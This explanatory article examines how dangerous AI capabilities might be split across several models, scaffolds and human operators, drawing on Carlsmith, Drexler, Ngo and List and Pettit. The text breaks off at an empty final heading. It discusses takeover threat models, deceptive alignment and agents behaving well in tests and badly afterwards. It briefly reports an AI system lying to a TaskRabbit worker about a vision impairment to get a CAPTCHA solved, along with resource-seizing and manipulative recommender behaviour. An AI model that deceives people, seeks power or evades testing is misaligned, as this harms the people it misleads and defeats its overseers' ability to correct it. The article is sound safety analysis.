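# Dangerous capability bundles spread across several AI systems and human operators

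## The three properties and the ways they can be divided

Many arguments that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe concern a system with three properties at once. The system outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as research, hacking or persuasion (advanced capability). It makes and carries out plans to achieve an objective (agentic planning). It also models the world well enough to predict the effects of gaining or losing power (strategic awareness). Together, these properties form a capability bundle.

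Writers on the subject usually picture the bundle inside one AI model, a trained program that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. In practice a model is often only one component of a composite system. Ordinary software calls it repeatedly and stores its results, other models do parts of the work, and people do the rest or approve it. The whole system can do things that none of its components does alone, so it might be dangerous even when none of them is. Keeping the three properties in separate models is a safety measure if the danger requires all three in one model. Otherwise, people who test models one at a time may miss the danger.

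### Carlsmith's argument

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the worry into six premises about the years up to 2070, each conditional on those before it: (1) it will become possible and affordable to build systems with the whole bundle; (2) there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them; (3) systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that sometimes do but still look attractive enough to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and together do more than a trillion dollars of damage; (5) this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the chance that all six are true at about 5 percent, and raised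 it to more than 10 percent in May 2022.

The first premise introduces the bundle, and the rest of the argument is about systems that have it, so the argument depends heavily on how the bundle is defined.

Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. Carlsmith lists scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. This is a lower bar than "human-level AI" or superintelligence, since a system could meet it in a few fields and be very weak in others.

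Agentic planning means using models of the world to make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, qualifies because it uses a model of the game to choose moves that lead to a win. Thermostats and forest fires do not qualify, and neither does a language model that merely writes an excellent business plan when a user asks for one. Carlsmith explained in a 2025 essay that such a model does not choose its text by predicting the text's consequences and preferring them to others.

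Strategic awareness is a matter of what the planner's model of the world covers. A strategically aware planner could answer questions such as "what would happen if I had access to more computing power?" about as well as a human can, and would use the same knowledge in its plans. AlphaGo fails here because its world ends at the edge of the board. Carlsmith thought the self-driving cars of 2021 failed too, although they plan. (AlphaGo arguably lacks advanced capability as well, since beating every human at Go brings little power.)

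Power helps with almost any objective, so an agent with a faulty objective has a reason to acquire it. The three properties matter together because strategic awareness lets the agent recognize that reason, planning lets it act on it, and advanced capability makes the attempt worth worrying about. The idea that some means serve almost any end is called instrumental convergence. The usual list of convergent goals includes staying in operation, keeping one's objectives unchanged, improving one's abilities and acquiring resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats many if not all of them as forms of power-seeking. Carlsmith's early example is an OpenAI experiment with simulated hide-and-seek, in which the hiders received rewards only for staying out of sight but learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place. He admits that it is unclear how much planning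 this involved.

Misaligned behaviour is unintended behaviour that comes from a system's objectives, and it need not involve seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, stops supplying one of two towns during certain storms. People may suffer badly, but the system does not hack into extra computers or resist when engineers take it off the grid.

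That resistance separates the failure Carlsmith fears from an ordinary accident. When a plane crashes or a nuclear plant melts down, the damage may be hard to clean up, but it doesn't actively resist the cleanup. A power-seeking agent would work against the people trying to contain it. It would have a motive to behave well in tests and badly afterwards, which undermines the usual way of finding faults. It might also copy itself or gain resources, so each delay would make correction harder. Engineers made planes safe partly by learning from crashes, and he doubts there would be as much opportunity to learn from failures here.

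The step from "power would be useful" to "the agent will seize it" is open to dispute. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument requires agents that pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he finds that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems establish this. Carlsmith has moved some way toward this view. In the 2025 essay, he wrote that he had left instrumental convergence too amorphous in some earlier work, and that one must look at all of an agent's options, considering its chance of success, how bad failure would be, what it would have to do on the way, and how good the alternative is.

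Thorstad's objection applies to both one model and many, but division may weaken it in one respect. A component's scruples can restrain a plan only if the component can see the plan. If it sees only its own step, it may find nothing objectionable. Shen, Zhu and colleagues observed something similar in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), where members of AI teams lost sight of ethical limits on the whole task.

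### What the definitions leave open

Carlsmith's definitions do not fix the number of models. A system with advanced capability "can consist of many smaller systems interacting", provided that together they come close to automating the task fully. He also does not assume that the parts of a planner must themselves be planners, and he sketches an automated chief executive whose separate parts do not plan. This fits his test for planning, which counts a system as a planner if treating it as one predicts its behaviour well, whatever goes on inside. An observer can apply that test to a group of programs as easily as to a single program.

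Strategic awareness is harder to divide among components. Carlsmith ties it to the models that a planner uses in making its plans, so knowledge about power counts only if it reaches whatever does the planning. A company could run a language model with extensive knowledge of political history next to a scheduling program that never uses its output, and the pair would have no strategic awareness in his sense. Determining whether a composite system has the bundle therefore requires knowing how its components connect as well as what each can do.

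Carlsmith classes agent-like groups in which humans play a central part, such as nations and corporations, as human, but adds that this does not necessarily make them harmless. The 2025 essay likewise excludes agents with significant human parts from its "AI agents". These choices define his subject and don't imply that mixed systems are safe. He also remarks that if a person's step does not meaningfully constrain the whole system, it may not matter whether a person or a machine performs it.

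So a critic who doubts that one model will have the full bundle has answered only part of the worry. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) start from a similar premise, that individual models had patchy skills, reasoning expertly on hard problems but making embarrassing mistakes on easy ones. They infer that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task that humans routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents that hand each task to whichever agent does it best. One reason they give is that the strongest model is too expensive for most jobs, so there is demand for cheaper specialists. They also warn that nobody may recognize such a patchwork immediately, because there is no single system to test.

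### Three ways of dividing the bundle

A composite system also needs a lasting objective. Carlsmith's 2021 definition of planning includes systems that plan only after someone gives them a task, but the 2025 essay adds that dangerous power-seeking requires some concern with outcomes over a long enough period. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding job has little time to benefit from stolen computing power. The objective, like the other ingredients, can come from outside the model.

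| Arrangement | Capability | Planning | Strategic awareness | Lasting objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold around one model | The model | The model proposes steps; the scaffold stores and runs them | The model, if its knowledge enters the plan | The user sets it; the scaffold keeps it |
| Pipeline of several models | Specialist models | A coordinating model, or the designer who fixed the order of steps | The coordinating model, or no component | Whoever ordered the work |
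| Organization of people and models | Mostly the models | Mostly people | Mostly people | The people in charge |

A scaffold is ordinary software that calls a model repeatedly and gives it memory, tools and instructions. In an assistant that books holidays, for example, the model supplies information about airlines and hotels, and the scaffold stores the traveller's request and the results so far and includes them in each call. A bare language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) does not class it as an agent. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a fuller scaffold, in which files record the system's beliefs, desires, plans and observations in plain language. The model and the software then plan jointly. The objective comes from the traveller and is stored as text in a file, where someone can read or change it.

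A model does not need to understand power to book a holiday, but it may have some understanding of it anyway. As Carlsmith noted, training a system on huge amounts of internet text is unlikely to keep it ignorant of its strategic situation.

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate a pipeline with a financial report. A coordinating agent asks another agent to find market news and company filings. A different agent extracts figures such as revenue and net income, and one that can run code analyses the trends. The coordinator then writes the summary. No agent in the example could produce the report alone. The specialists supply the skill, the coordinator supplies the plan, and the client supplies an objective that lasts as long as the job. Strategic awareness may be missing, because a report on last year's revenue does not need it. A pipeline that prepared a hostile takeover would need it, most naturally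 in the coordinator. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork could also form without a coordinator, through agents that borrow or buy one another's skills. It would then be much harder to locate the objective, or to tell whether there is one.

An election campaign is an everyday example of people and models working together. The models predict which voters are wavering and write messages to them. The campaign manager decides which districts to contest, understands what winning office would bring, and pursues that aim for months, while a call to a model may last seconds. The model needs only the first property in the bundle. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, which restates the argument with three very similar properties, accepts a version of this division. It says that an AI system without good awareness of its situation would still need a human in the loop to do valuable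 work, meaning a person whose decision or approval is required.

The roles can also be reversed, with an AI system pursuing the goal and people supplying the skills it lacks. A person's involvement is therefore weak evidence that a person is directing the process. Tomašev and colleagues consider a collective of AI agents that sets its own objectives and hires people only for narrow expert tasks or physical work. 80,000 Hours recounts a small case from early 2023, in which an AI system could not solve a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to block bots. The system hired a worker through Taskrabbit, told him that it had a vision impairment, and got him to solve the puzzle.

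There are four main views on how much of the danger remains when the properties are divided among systems and people. One view, which the engineer Eric Drexler developed in his model of AI services, is that many systems with bounded tasks, limited time and limited resources are safer than one general agent. A common reply is that services that coordinate well enough amount to an agent again, with all three properties and the same reasons to seek power. Others argue that a capable model can be dangerous without planning or strategic awareness of its own, because malicious people or failing institutions can supply what it lacks. Some hold that many systems, each doing a narrow job, can cause a catastrophe through their interactions even if they share no goal.

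## The case that AI services are safer than a single agent

The fullest case for dividing the bundle is Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a 200-page technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Most earlier writing on the dangers of advanced AI, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), had modelled advanced AI as one rational agent pursuing a goal. Drexler thought this model was based too closely on human beings. A person learns, acts, stays alive and pursues goals with the same brain, but engineers can give those functions to different programs or leave some of them out. He proposed describing AI by the bounded services it performs for clients, such as translating a text or designing an aircraft. He called a full range of these services, including developing new services, "comprehensive AI services".

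The proposal is partly a forecast and partly advice. Drexler believed AI development was already going this way, and he wanted developers to stay on the path deliberately because it was safer.

### General ability without a general agent

The argument starts with AI research, which consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as inventing training methods, searching for better network designs, building tests, designing chips and talking to customers. None of these tasks requires a system that can do everything. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate these too, one at a time. By 2019, programs were already searching for better network designs and training algorithms, although people still had to define the options to search through.

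Each task AI takes over speeds up work on the rest, so progress could become extremely fast. Writers since the 1960s have called this an intelligence explosion and usually imagined one machine improving itself. In Drexler's version, the technology improves without any program having to rewrite itself.

Suppose a hospital wants software that reads a new kind of scan. One service discusses the request with the doctors, and another proposes a design. Others train the software and look for faults. After release, a monitoring service collects errors for the next version. The finished scan reader contains none of these development services, and its makers can test it as a fixed piece of software. Earlier development services built the current ones, a regress Drexler calls "loopy, not infinite".

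General ability then belongs to the collection of services as a whole. If the collection can produce a service for any task someone requests, including scientific research and long-term planning, it can do what people expected of a general agent. No component needs a goal beyond its own task, and the clients decide which tasks are worth doing.

This depends on separating learning from competence. A brilliant scientist who took a drug that blocked new long-term memories would still be able to solve hard problems. In software the separation is routine, since developers can train a model, freeze it and release it, and it will perform without changing. (A scaffold that saves notes between calls weakens this protection, because the behaviour of the whole system can change while the model stays the same.)

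### The translator that knows about power

Drexler's main example is language translation. To translate every kind of text well, a system would need to know a great deal about subjects such as psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, but its task would still be to take in one text and put out another. If developers train it for both quality and efficiency, training should remove any computation it spends on other things. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the report describes a hypothetical superintelligent translator that handles complicated puns across several languages but is still just a translation app.

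A translation system might contain information about how governments fall and what a program could do with a stolen data centre. But it lacks strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense, because no planner uses that information.

Drexler supports the example with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A very intelligent machine could therefore have a small goal, though people usually cite the thesis to show that it could have a terrible one. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky once remarked that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could lead a machine to turn all the resources it could reach into chess-playing hardware. But a system with one second to choose a move, and no concern with anything later, would gain nothing from taking those resources. Drexler thinks that essentially all practical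 tasks have natural limits or can have limits imposed on them.

Translation is a favourable case, though, because the job ends with the text and later events don't count towards it. Running a business for a year is different, because money and reputation carry over from month to month and competitors respond. Drexler leaves open how many tasks resemble translation, and warns that the same broad understanding could create enormous risks if autonomous corporations used it to maximize profit without constraint. The efficiency argument is also limited, because training can remove wasteful planning only if the planning lowers the score.

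### Why a group of rational agents need not be one agent

Section 6 of the report argues against the common objection that dividing work among highly intelligent, rational systems achieves nothing because the group will behave as one powerful agent anyway. It begins with the theorem that makes this objection look plausible.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied choices between gambles, such as a coin toss for a holiday against the certainty of a small prize. They put four conditions on an agent's preferences:

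- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two it prefers.

If all four hold, there is a utility function *u*, which gives each outcome a number, such that the agent prefers gamble L to gamble M exactly when

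E_L[*u*] > E_M[*u*],

where E stands for the average weighted by probability. The agent therefore acts as if it were maximizing expected utility.

Drexler argues that an AI system can be rational without having a utility function over the future of the world, so even a highly rational system need not try to reshape the world. Trivial systems satisfy the conditions for rationality. A program that never does anything satisfies them, and so does one that is indifferent between all outcomes, since its utility function *u* can be constant. A system that acts only once also satisfies them, however sophisticated the computation behind that act, because *u* can be 1 for the option it took and 0 for everything else. The conditions require a system's choices to be consistent with one another, which doesn't require the system to care about the future state of the world. By the orthogonality thesis,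 high intelligence doesn't add such a concern either.

A group is even less likely to meet the theorem's conditions. Its members' utilities have no natural total, because multiplying one agent's *u* by ten doesn't change its choices but gives it ten times the weight in a sum. Voting does not solve the problem. Suppose three planning services rank three designs from best to worst. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. By two votes to one, the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each service is consistent, but no utility function can represent the majority's preferences, because *u*(A) would have to be greater than itself.

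Rational agents can also reach an outcome that all of them like less than another available one. A single agent that gave positive weight to each of their utilities would not choose that outcome. This failure to cooperate can be useful to the client. Developers can set one service to propose plans and another to find faults in them, and can use fixed programs that cannot negotiate with each other. Drexler argues separately that collusion between such systems would be fragile. A client can also ask one service about another's answer, an option that is left out when the whole group is modeled as a single entity.

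This is a good argument against the claim that a group *must* become an agent, but it is less reassuring about whether one *might*. People and companies violate the four conditions all the time and still accumulate power. A more useful notion for safety is a unified agent, which is a system of one or many parts whose behaviour is best predicted by a single lasting set of objectives. A group can come close to this while remaining somewhat inconsistent. Drexler accepts that someone could combine services into a system that behaves like a unitary agent, and that evolution made powerful agents out of simpler cognitive systems. His argument shifts the burden of proof to those who fear an agent made of services, who have to explain what would join the services together.

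### How broad systems coordinate narrow ones

Organizations can already do many things that no individual can. A chemical company employs chemists, accountants, mechanical engineers and people who deal with customers. They can learn their jobs in parallel because each field needs little from the others, and the manager who coordinates them needs only a small part of what each knows. Drexler thinks a single opaque system that did all this work would have the same divisions, but nobody could see them. He found a small version of this in a translation network from 2017. One component passed sentence fragments to a few of the network's thousands of "experts", which were smaller networks that all started with the same design but specialized during training.

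Section 39 of the report sketches how a large collection of services might find the right one for a job. Neural networks often represent an image or a sentence as a long list of numbers, a vector, so that similar things have vectors pointing in similar directions. One could represent tasks and services in the same way. If *q* is the vector for a request and *k* the vector for a service, their similarity is

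cos(*q*, *k*) = *q* · *k* / (‖*q*‖ ‖*k*‖).

The similarity score between two vectors is close to 1 for a good match. With hundreds of dimensions, it is nearly always close to 0 for two vectors chosen at random, so good matches stand out. The system sends the request to the services with the closest vectors.

Drexler pictures the services as tiles on a floor. Each tile covers the tasks that one service can do, and a more general service has a larger tile. A request that falls into a gap between tiles goes to a slower and more expensive service, which trains a new model for it. If that fails, automated research looks for a new design or training method. The user sees a single interface. Searching on this scale was already practical. The online retailer Alibaba matched products to customers with an algorithm that could find the hundred or so nearest vectors among more than ten million in milliseconds.

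Looking up a service in this way needs no lasting objective. Building a factory also requires something to break the project into parts, put them in order and detect when the plan has failed. Drexler treats this coordination as one more service, and he expects the full set of services to provide what people wanted from a well-behaved general agent. The coordinator would then do much of the planning, so the safety of the arrangement would depend heavily on keeping its task bounded.

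### What Drexler concedes

Section 14 of the report is titled "The AI-services model brings ample risks". People already use AI products to do deliberate harm, and better services would help them do more of it. A full range of services would include building a dangerous, self-modifying agent. Drexler thought it likely that someone would build a general agent of the classic kind unless others actively prevented it, because so many people wanted to. He hoped the world would by then have strong AI-based security services to contain it. He also expected addictive products that harm the people who enjoy them.

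In one of his examples, a learning system has access to the internet and to other AI services, and its owner has told it to maximize the flow of money into certain accounts. The system could bet on a fall in share prices and then cause the fall by crashing a power grid. Its objective has no natural end, and it can get much of the skill it needs from the other services. Limits on the individual services would not by themselves prevent this.

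Drexler also concedes a point central to his model, that there is no sharp line between agents and other systems. He warns that connected services could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and he asks for research into the conditions that would prevent it. Until someone can state those conditions, the claim that services are safer applies to designs whose connections people understand, and it is hard to extend to whatever collection of services emerges from the market.

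### Language models and the open agency

OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 a month after the report appeared. GPT-2's successors were single models that could translate, write code, summarize documents and answer medical questions. Drexler had argued that combining such varied abilities in a single agent would be too complicated. By 2023 he accepted that these models had weakened that argument and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He still expected developers to put general models into specialized roles.

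Drexler set out such an arrangement in 2023 as the "open agency model". Someone prompts several models with a goal, and they write alternative plans. Other models compare and criticize the plans and help select one, and most are discarded. Agents with budgets and deadlines then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while separate monitors check the results so that people can revise it. Drexler thinks a single agent is fine for driving a car or playing a board game, where decisions come quickly, and recommends the open agency model for projects such as building a factory or developing a drug.

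In a system of AI services, a planning model receives its goal with each request, so it has less reason to defend that goal than an agent with a lasting goal of its own. Other components have to carry out the plan, so the planner must write it in a form they can use, and people can often read it too.

The open agency divides work into roles, any of which may go to an arbitrarily capable model. In the simplest picture of AI services, each component is harmless partly because it lacks some ability or understanding. But in an open agency, the same model could propose a plan, criticize it and carry it out in separate calls, with great ability and a full understanding of power each time. Safety then depends on limits to what each call may see and do, and on the independence of the critics. Drexler asks for diverse critics, which matters because copies of one model may miss the same faults. He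 also notes that language models can take on characters that act as agents, and that some of these characters have threatened people or talked of conquering the world.

His later essays in the newsletter *AI Prospects* extend the same line of thought. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (January 2025) argues that people can use very capable systems for safety work without having to trust them. *Orchestrating Intelligence* (June 2025) describes models that direct specialized agents, so that being a generalist becomes a specialized role. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (November 2025) discusses how biological evolution has shaped people's intuitions about intelligence.

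*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on 27 of these essays, gives the reasoning in more detail. Evolution built self-preservation into every intelligence that people had met before AI, because organisms that did not preserve themselves left few descendants. Developers instead select models for how well they perform tasks. A model may reason about its own survival, or pursue a goal when the context calls for it, but Drexler regards this as learned behaviour that need not organize everything else the model does. He grants that systems with persistent, unbounded goals would tend to seek resources and preserve themselves, but he disagrees that high capability brings such goals with it.

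He lists deceptive alignment among the remaining risks, which he calls problems of engineering and governance. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training to protect aims it would pursue later. Such a model would have an objective that outlasts its task, which fits awkwardly with the rest of his view. If ordinary training can produce one, then dangerous goals may be hard to avoid even if, as he says, they depend on design choices.

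### How the forecasts have fared

The forecast about AI research has been the most accurate. Developers have used models to generate training data for other models and to judge those models' answers, and automation has spread through the research process without a single program that redesigns itself. The emphasis on combining components has also held up well. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* cites a 2024 observation by Berkeley AI researchers that the best results increasingly came from systems with several components.

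The report did worse on how specialization would come about. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 critique, says that the report neglected foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many uses, and left the impression that people would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. The critique allows that Drexler may not have meant this, and the report did discuss adapting trained networks to neighbouring tasks. But it also called generality "a challenge, not a default", and Drexler found it difficult to imagine what a single system that generalized across the whole range of human knowledge could mean. A comment on the critique goes further and describes a trend towards one huge system that acts as a unified entity. A mixture has emerged, in which a small number of general models run as a very large number of copies in different roles.

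The forecast about agents is the hardest to assess. In 2019 Drexler argued that general agents offered no compelling value over services, and he judged the incentives to build risky self-transforming agents remarkably small. Companies now sell general-purpose agents widely. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo et al., 2025) describes rapid adoption of autonomous agents that trade and coordinate too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to oversee directly. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic essay, says he has underexplored the question of when people might still want agents.

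In his defence, these products are mostly not the agents he had in mind. They do not rewrite themselves, and they usually stop when the job is done. The *Framework* retrospective accordingly treats "agentic" products as ways of organizing work on particular tasks. This describes their objectives fairly but leaves out how they plan. The translator's knowledge of power was harmless because nothing used it to make plans. In an agent built on a general language model, the network that holds this knowledge also does the planning, so safety has to come from the limits on the task and the checks around the model.

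## The reply that combined services can form one agent

In his report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler argued that a group of rational systems need not behave like one rational agent, but he accepted that someone could combine services into a system that does behave like one. Carlsmith sketches such a system, in which a company that wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning connects several programs, none of which has the whole capability bundle.

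### An automated chief executive

Carlsmith's toy example has four components:

- A forecaster predicts a plan's effect on the company's long-term earnings.
- A plan writer produces plans that the forecaster expects to bring high earnings.
- A reviewer predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical.
- A dispatcher breaks a plan into tasks and assigns them to further systems.

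Suppose that the company makes furniture and that the plan writer has produced three plans. The forecaster expects a new factory to add $40 million to earnings over ten years, buying the main rival to add $90 million, and secretly fixing prices with that rival to add $120 million. The reviewer gives the factory and the purchase a 97 percent chance of approval by the judges, and gives the price-fixing 2 percent. A few lines of ordinary software then apply a rule:

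choose the plan *p* with the highest *E*(*p*) among those with *J*(*p*) ≥ 0.95,

where *E* is the forecast of earnings and *J* is the chance of approval. The company buys its rival, and the dispatcher sends the work to services that value companies, draft contracts and arrange loans.

None of the four components is trying to raise the company's earnings. The forecaster's task is to be accurate, which it can do equally well for a failing company. The plan writer's task is to get high forecasts, so it would produce the same plans even if the forecasts were badly wrong. The reviewer only estimates a probability, and the dispatcher would split up a charity's plan in the same way. Yet the whole system chooses actions for their expected effect on earnings and carries them out, which is agentic planning as Carlsmith defines it.

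The system also has strategic awareness. To estimate what the purchase is worth, the forecaster has to model what a company can do once it has no serious competitor, and that estimate determines which plan the system chooses. The company gains power because power is profitable, although no component has a preference for power.

One can locate the objective by changing the components one at a time. Without the dispatcher, the company has good plans that nobody carries out, and Carlsmith does not count generating plans alone as agentic planning. If a human manager did the dispatcher's job instead, the company would pursue the same objective more slowly.

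Without the reviewer, the price-fixing plan is chosen. The full objective was to raise earnings by means that a panel would accept, and the reviewer supplied the requirement about means.

A better plan writer finds more profitable plans without changing the objective, so it mainly supplies ability. It can still steer the company by leaving plans out, because the rule can only choose among the plans it receives. If the plan writer never suggests switching software suppliers, the company will never switch, however much money that would save.

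Replacing the forecaster has a much larger effect. If the new one predicts how many people the company will employ, the company pursues a larger workforce, even though the other three components are unchanged. If an engineer instead changes one word of the rule, from "highest" to "lowest", the same four components work to ruin the company. Most of the objective is therefore in the choice of what to forecast and in a rule that compares numbers, and neither would look dangerous to someone who tested the models one at a time.

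### Agency by design and by accident

Carlsmith stresses that nobody should be surprised by the automated chief executive's agency, because the company designed the system to plan. He also mentions a different possibility, that modular systems could interact in complex ways and behave like an agent although nobody designed them to. He gives it much less weight. His main reason for expecting systems with the whole bundle is that they would be useful, and he says that he would find it substantially comforting if they turned out not to be uniquely useful for some of the tasks people want done. (He quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who thinks that autonomous agents are what people and markets really want.)

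*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which proposes a definition of agents in terms of cause and effect, gives a small but concrete example of the accidental kind. A system that recommends content may learn to push users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. Tom Everitt, a co-author, and other researchers had earlier suggested dividing the work between two components to prevent this. A separate model of the user predicts clicks from the user's original opinions, and the recommender is rewarded based on those predictions instead of real clicks, so it should gain nothing by changing anyone's mind.

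Kenton and colleagues pointed out that this depends on where the user model came from. Developers commonly train such models on users' past behaviour, which already reflects how their opinions shifted after they saw recommended content. If people reacted to content differently, the data would be different, and so would the user model and the recommendations that training favours. The recommender's behaviour therefore adapts to the way it influences people, even though its designers tried to remove the incentive. A diagram of the finished system doesn't show this because the connection comes from the data used to train the user model.

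This makes accidental agency harder to deal with than designed agency. To learn what the furniture company's system is for, an engineer can read the rule and look up what the forecaster predicts. To learn what the recommender is for, the engineer would also need to know how someone else built the user model, perhaps years earlier.

### Why services might merge

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the proposal with Drexler several times, doubted in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that a world of services would stay divided. He argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

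Many tasks don't divide cleanly between services. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that he had formed from conversations and essays and kept revising as he wrote. He could not see how one service would hold that impression while another wrote the text. He accepted that a general AI system might have modules, but he thought that modules whose roles people specify, or even understand, would be less competitive than modules that training shapes without such limits. If any useful piece of computation counts as a service, then each lobe of the human brain is a service, and a collection of services can be as dangerous as any other agent.

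Ngo could point to machine learning in 2019, when networks trained on a whole task, from input to output, were already outperforming systems that engineers had divided into stages. This advantage requires enough data and computing power. On the hardest tasks at any given time, a structured system often works first, and an integrated one may replace it later. Replacing it makes the system somewhat less safe. Engineers can work out what information each service has when services pass readable messages through fixed channels, but components trained together may instead exchange long lists of numbers that people can't interpret.

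Ngo also expected many services to need the same mental abilities, so combining them in one system that learns new tasks quickly would be more efficient. This proved correct with general language models, although developers still divide the work by giving copies of one model different roles.

Ngo's argument about coordination is harder to answer. Drexler treated the coordinator as one more service, but Ngo thought this "overseer" would need a broad understanding of the world and superhuman planning. He thought developers would probably have to train it on arbitrarily long tasks. If it developed goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too. They would then disagree about whether a divided overseer could compete with a united one.

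Limiting the overseer's working time gives only limited protection. Suppose that one service spends an hour writing a ten-year plan, and another reads the plan and carries out the next step. Both tasks are bounded, but a good ten-year plan may include raising money early, keeping rivals weak and making sure that nobody cancels the project. The plan then contains the reasons to seek power, even though each service is limited. This is still better than having the same plan inside one opaque agent, because a person can read it and refuse to go ahead. That advantage disappears if the owner connects the two services directly to save time.

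Ngo expected that once a chief executive could no longer improve on an AI system's strategic advice, the company would have little reason to keep the executive, and its owners would be tempted to give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

### What a group can believe

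The furniture company's components work as one because a single rule selects the plan. Many groups have no such rule, and their members disagree. Majority voting can then produce a circular ranking, as in the earlier example of three planning services. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) discusses the discursive dilemma, a similar failure in groups that make yes-or-no judgments.

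Their example is a court with three judges. The law makes a defendant liable if there was a valid contract (*p*) and the defendant broke it (*q*), and not otherwise. The judges vote as follows:

| | *p*: valid contract | *q*: breach | *p* and *q*: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority on each question | yes | yes | **no** |
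| Majority on *p* and *q*, then logic | yes | yes | **yes** |

Each judge's views are consistent. But if the court takes a majority vote on every question, it holds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable. This contradicts the law all three judges accept.

A different voting system would not solve the problem. List and Pettit had proved in earlier work that no procedure can always turn consistent individual judgments into complete and consistent group judgments if it meets three conditions:

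- Universal domain: it accepts any combination of consistent individual judgments.
- Anonymity: it gives every member equal weight.
- Systematicity: the group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

In the court, for example, two judges accept *p*, two accept *q*, and two accept "not both *p* and *q*". Anonymity and systematicity require the court to treat these three statements the same way, because they have equal support. The court contradicts itself if it accepts all three, and also if it rejects all three, because it then has to accept their opposites, "not *p*", "not *q*" and "both *p* and *q*".

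This supports Drexler. A collection of services that settles every question by an equal vote is not guaranteed to have a coherent view of the world, even if all its members are rational.

The last row of the table shows how a group can become coherent. A coordinator takes the majority view on the contract and on the breach, and deduces from these whether the defendant is liable. This gives up systematicity, since the answer about liability no longer depends on what the judges think about liability. The court is now consistent, but it finds the defendant liable although two of its three judges disagree. A short program would be enough to act as the coordinator, which needs no great intelligence or aims of its own.

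The result can differ even more from the members' own judgments. Suppose the furniture company uses three reviewing services and should carry out a plan only if it is profitable, legal and safe. One service finds the plan profitable and legal but unsafe, another finds it profitable and safe but illegal, and the third finds it legal and safe but unprofitable. Each would reject the plan. But two of the three give a positive answer on each question, so a coordinator that follows the majority on each question approves it.

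This side of the dilemma is more worrying for anyone who tests components separately, because every reviewer in the example would reject the plan when tested and the company would still go ahead. A coordinator that asked each reviewer only for its overall verdict would stop the plan, so the danger comes from how the company combines the answers. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, concludes more generally that, to be rational, a group may have to stop tying its view on each question to its members' views on that question, and that in extreme cases no member shares the view on which the group acts.

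### From consistent judgments to an agent

A group with consistent judgments is not necessarily an agent, since a multiplication table is also consistent. According to List, an agent must have states that function as beliefs by representing how things are, and states that function as desires by representing how it would like things to be. It must also be able to act on its surroundings to pursue those desires in line with those beliefs.

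In the automated chief executive, the forecasts function as beliefs, the rule that favours higher earnings functions as a desire, and the dispatcher provides the ability to act. Only the system as a whole meets all three conditions for the company's objective.

List thinks that some human organizations meet these conditions too. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by treating it as an agent that maximizes profit, and scholars of international relations treat states in a similar way. List argues that if the best explanation of a group's behaviour has to treat the group as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one. He describes such groups as a kind of AI that runs on social rather than electronic hardware. The argument doesn't extend to every group that cooperates. Workers who go on strike may share an intention, but we can explain what happens by looking at the individual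 workers. A firm can still be an agent when its members disagree, as long as we need to treat it as one to explain what it does overall.

Philosophers have not settled whether group agents exist in this strong sense. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026), for instance, contrasts List and Pettit's account with one based on how human cooperation evolved. Engineers working on safety can often leave that question open. They need to know whether treating the system as one agent gives better predictions than treating it as a set of parts, and experiments can help answer that.

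### Testing for a single agent

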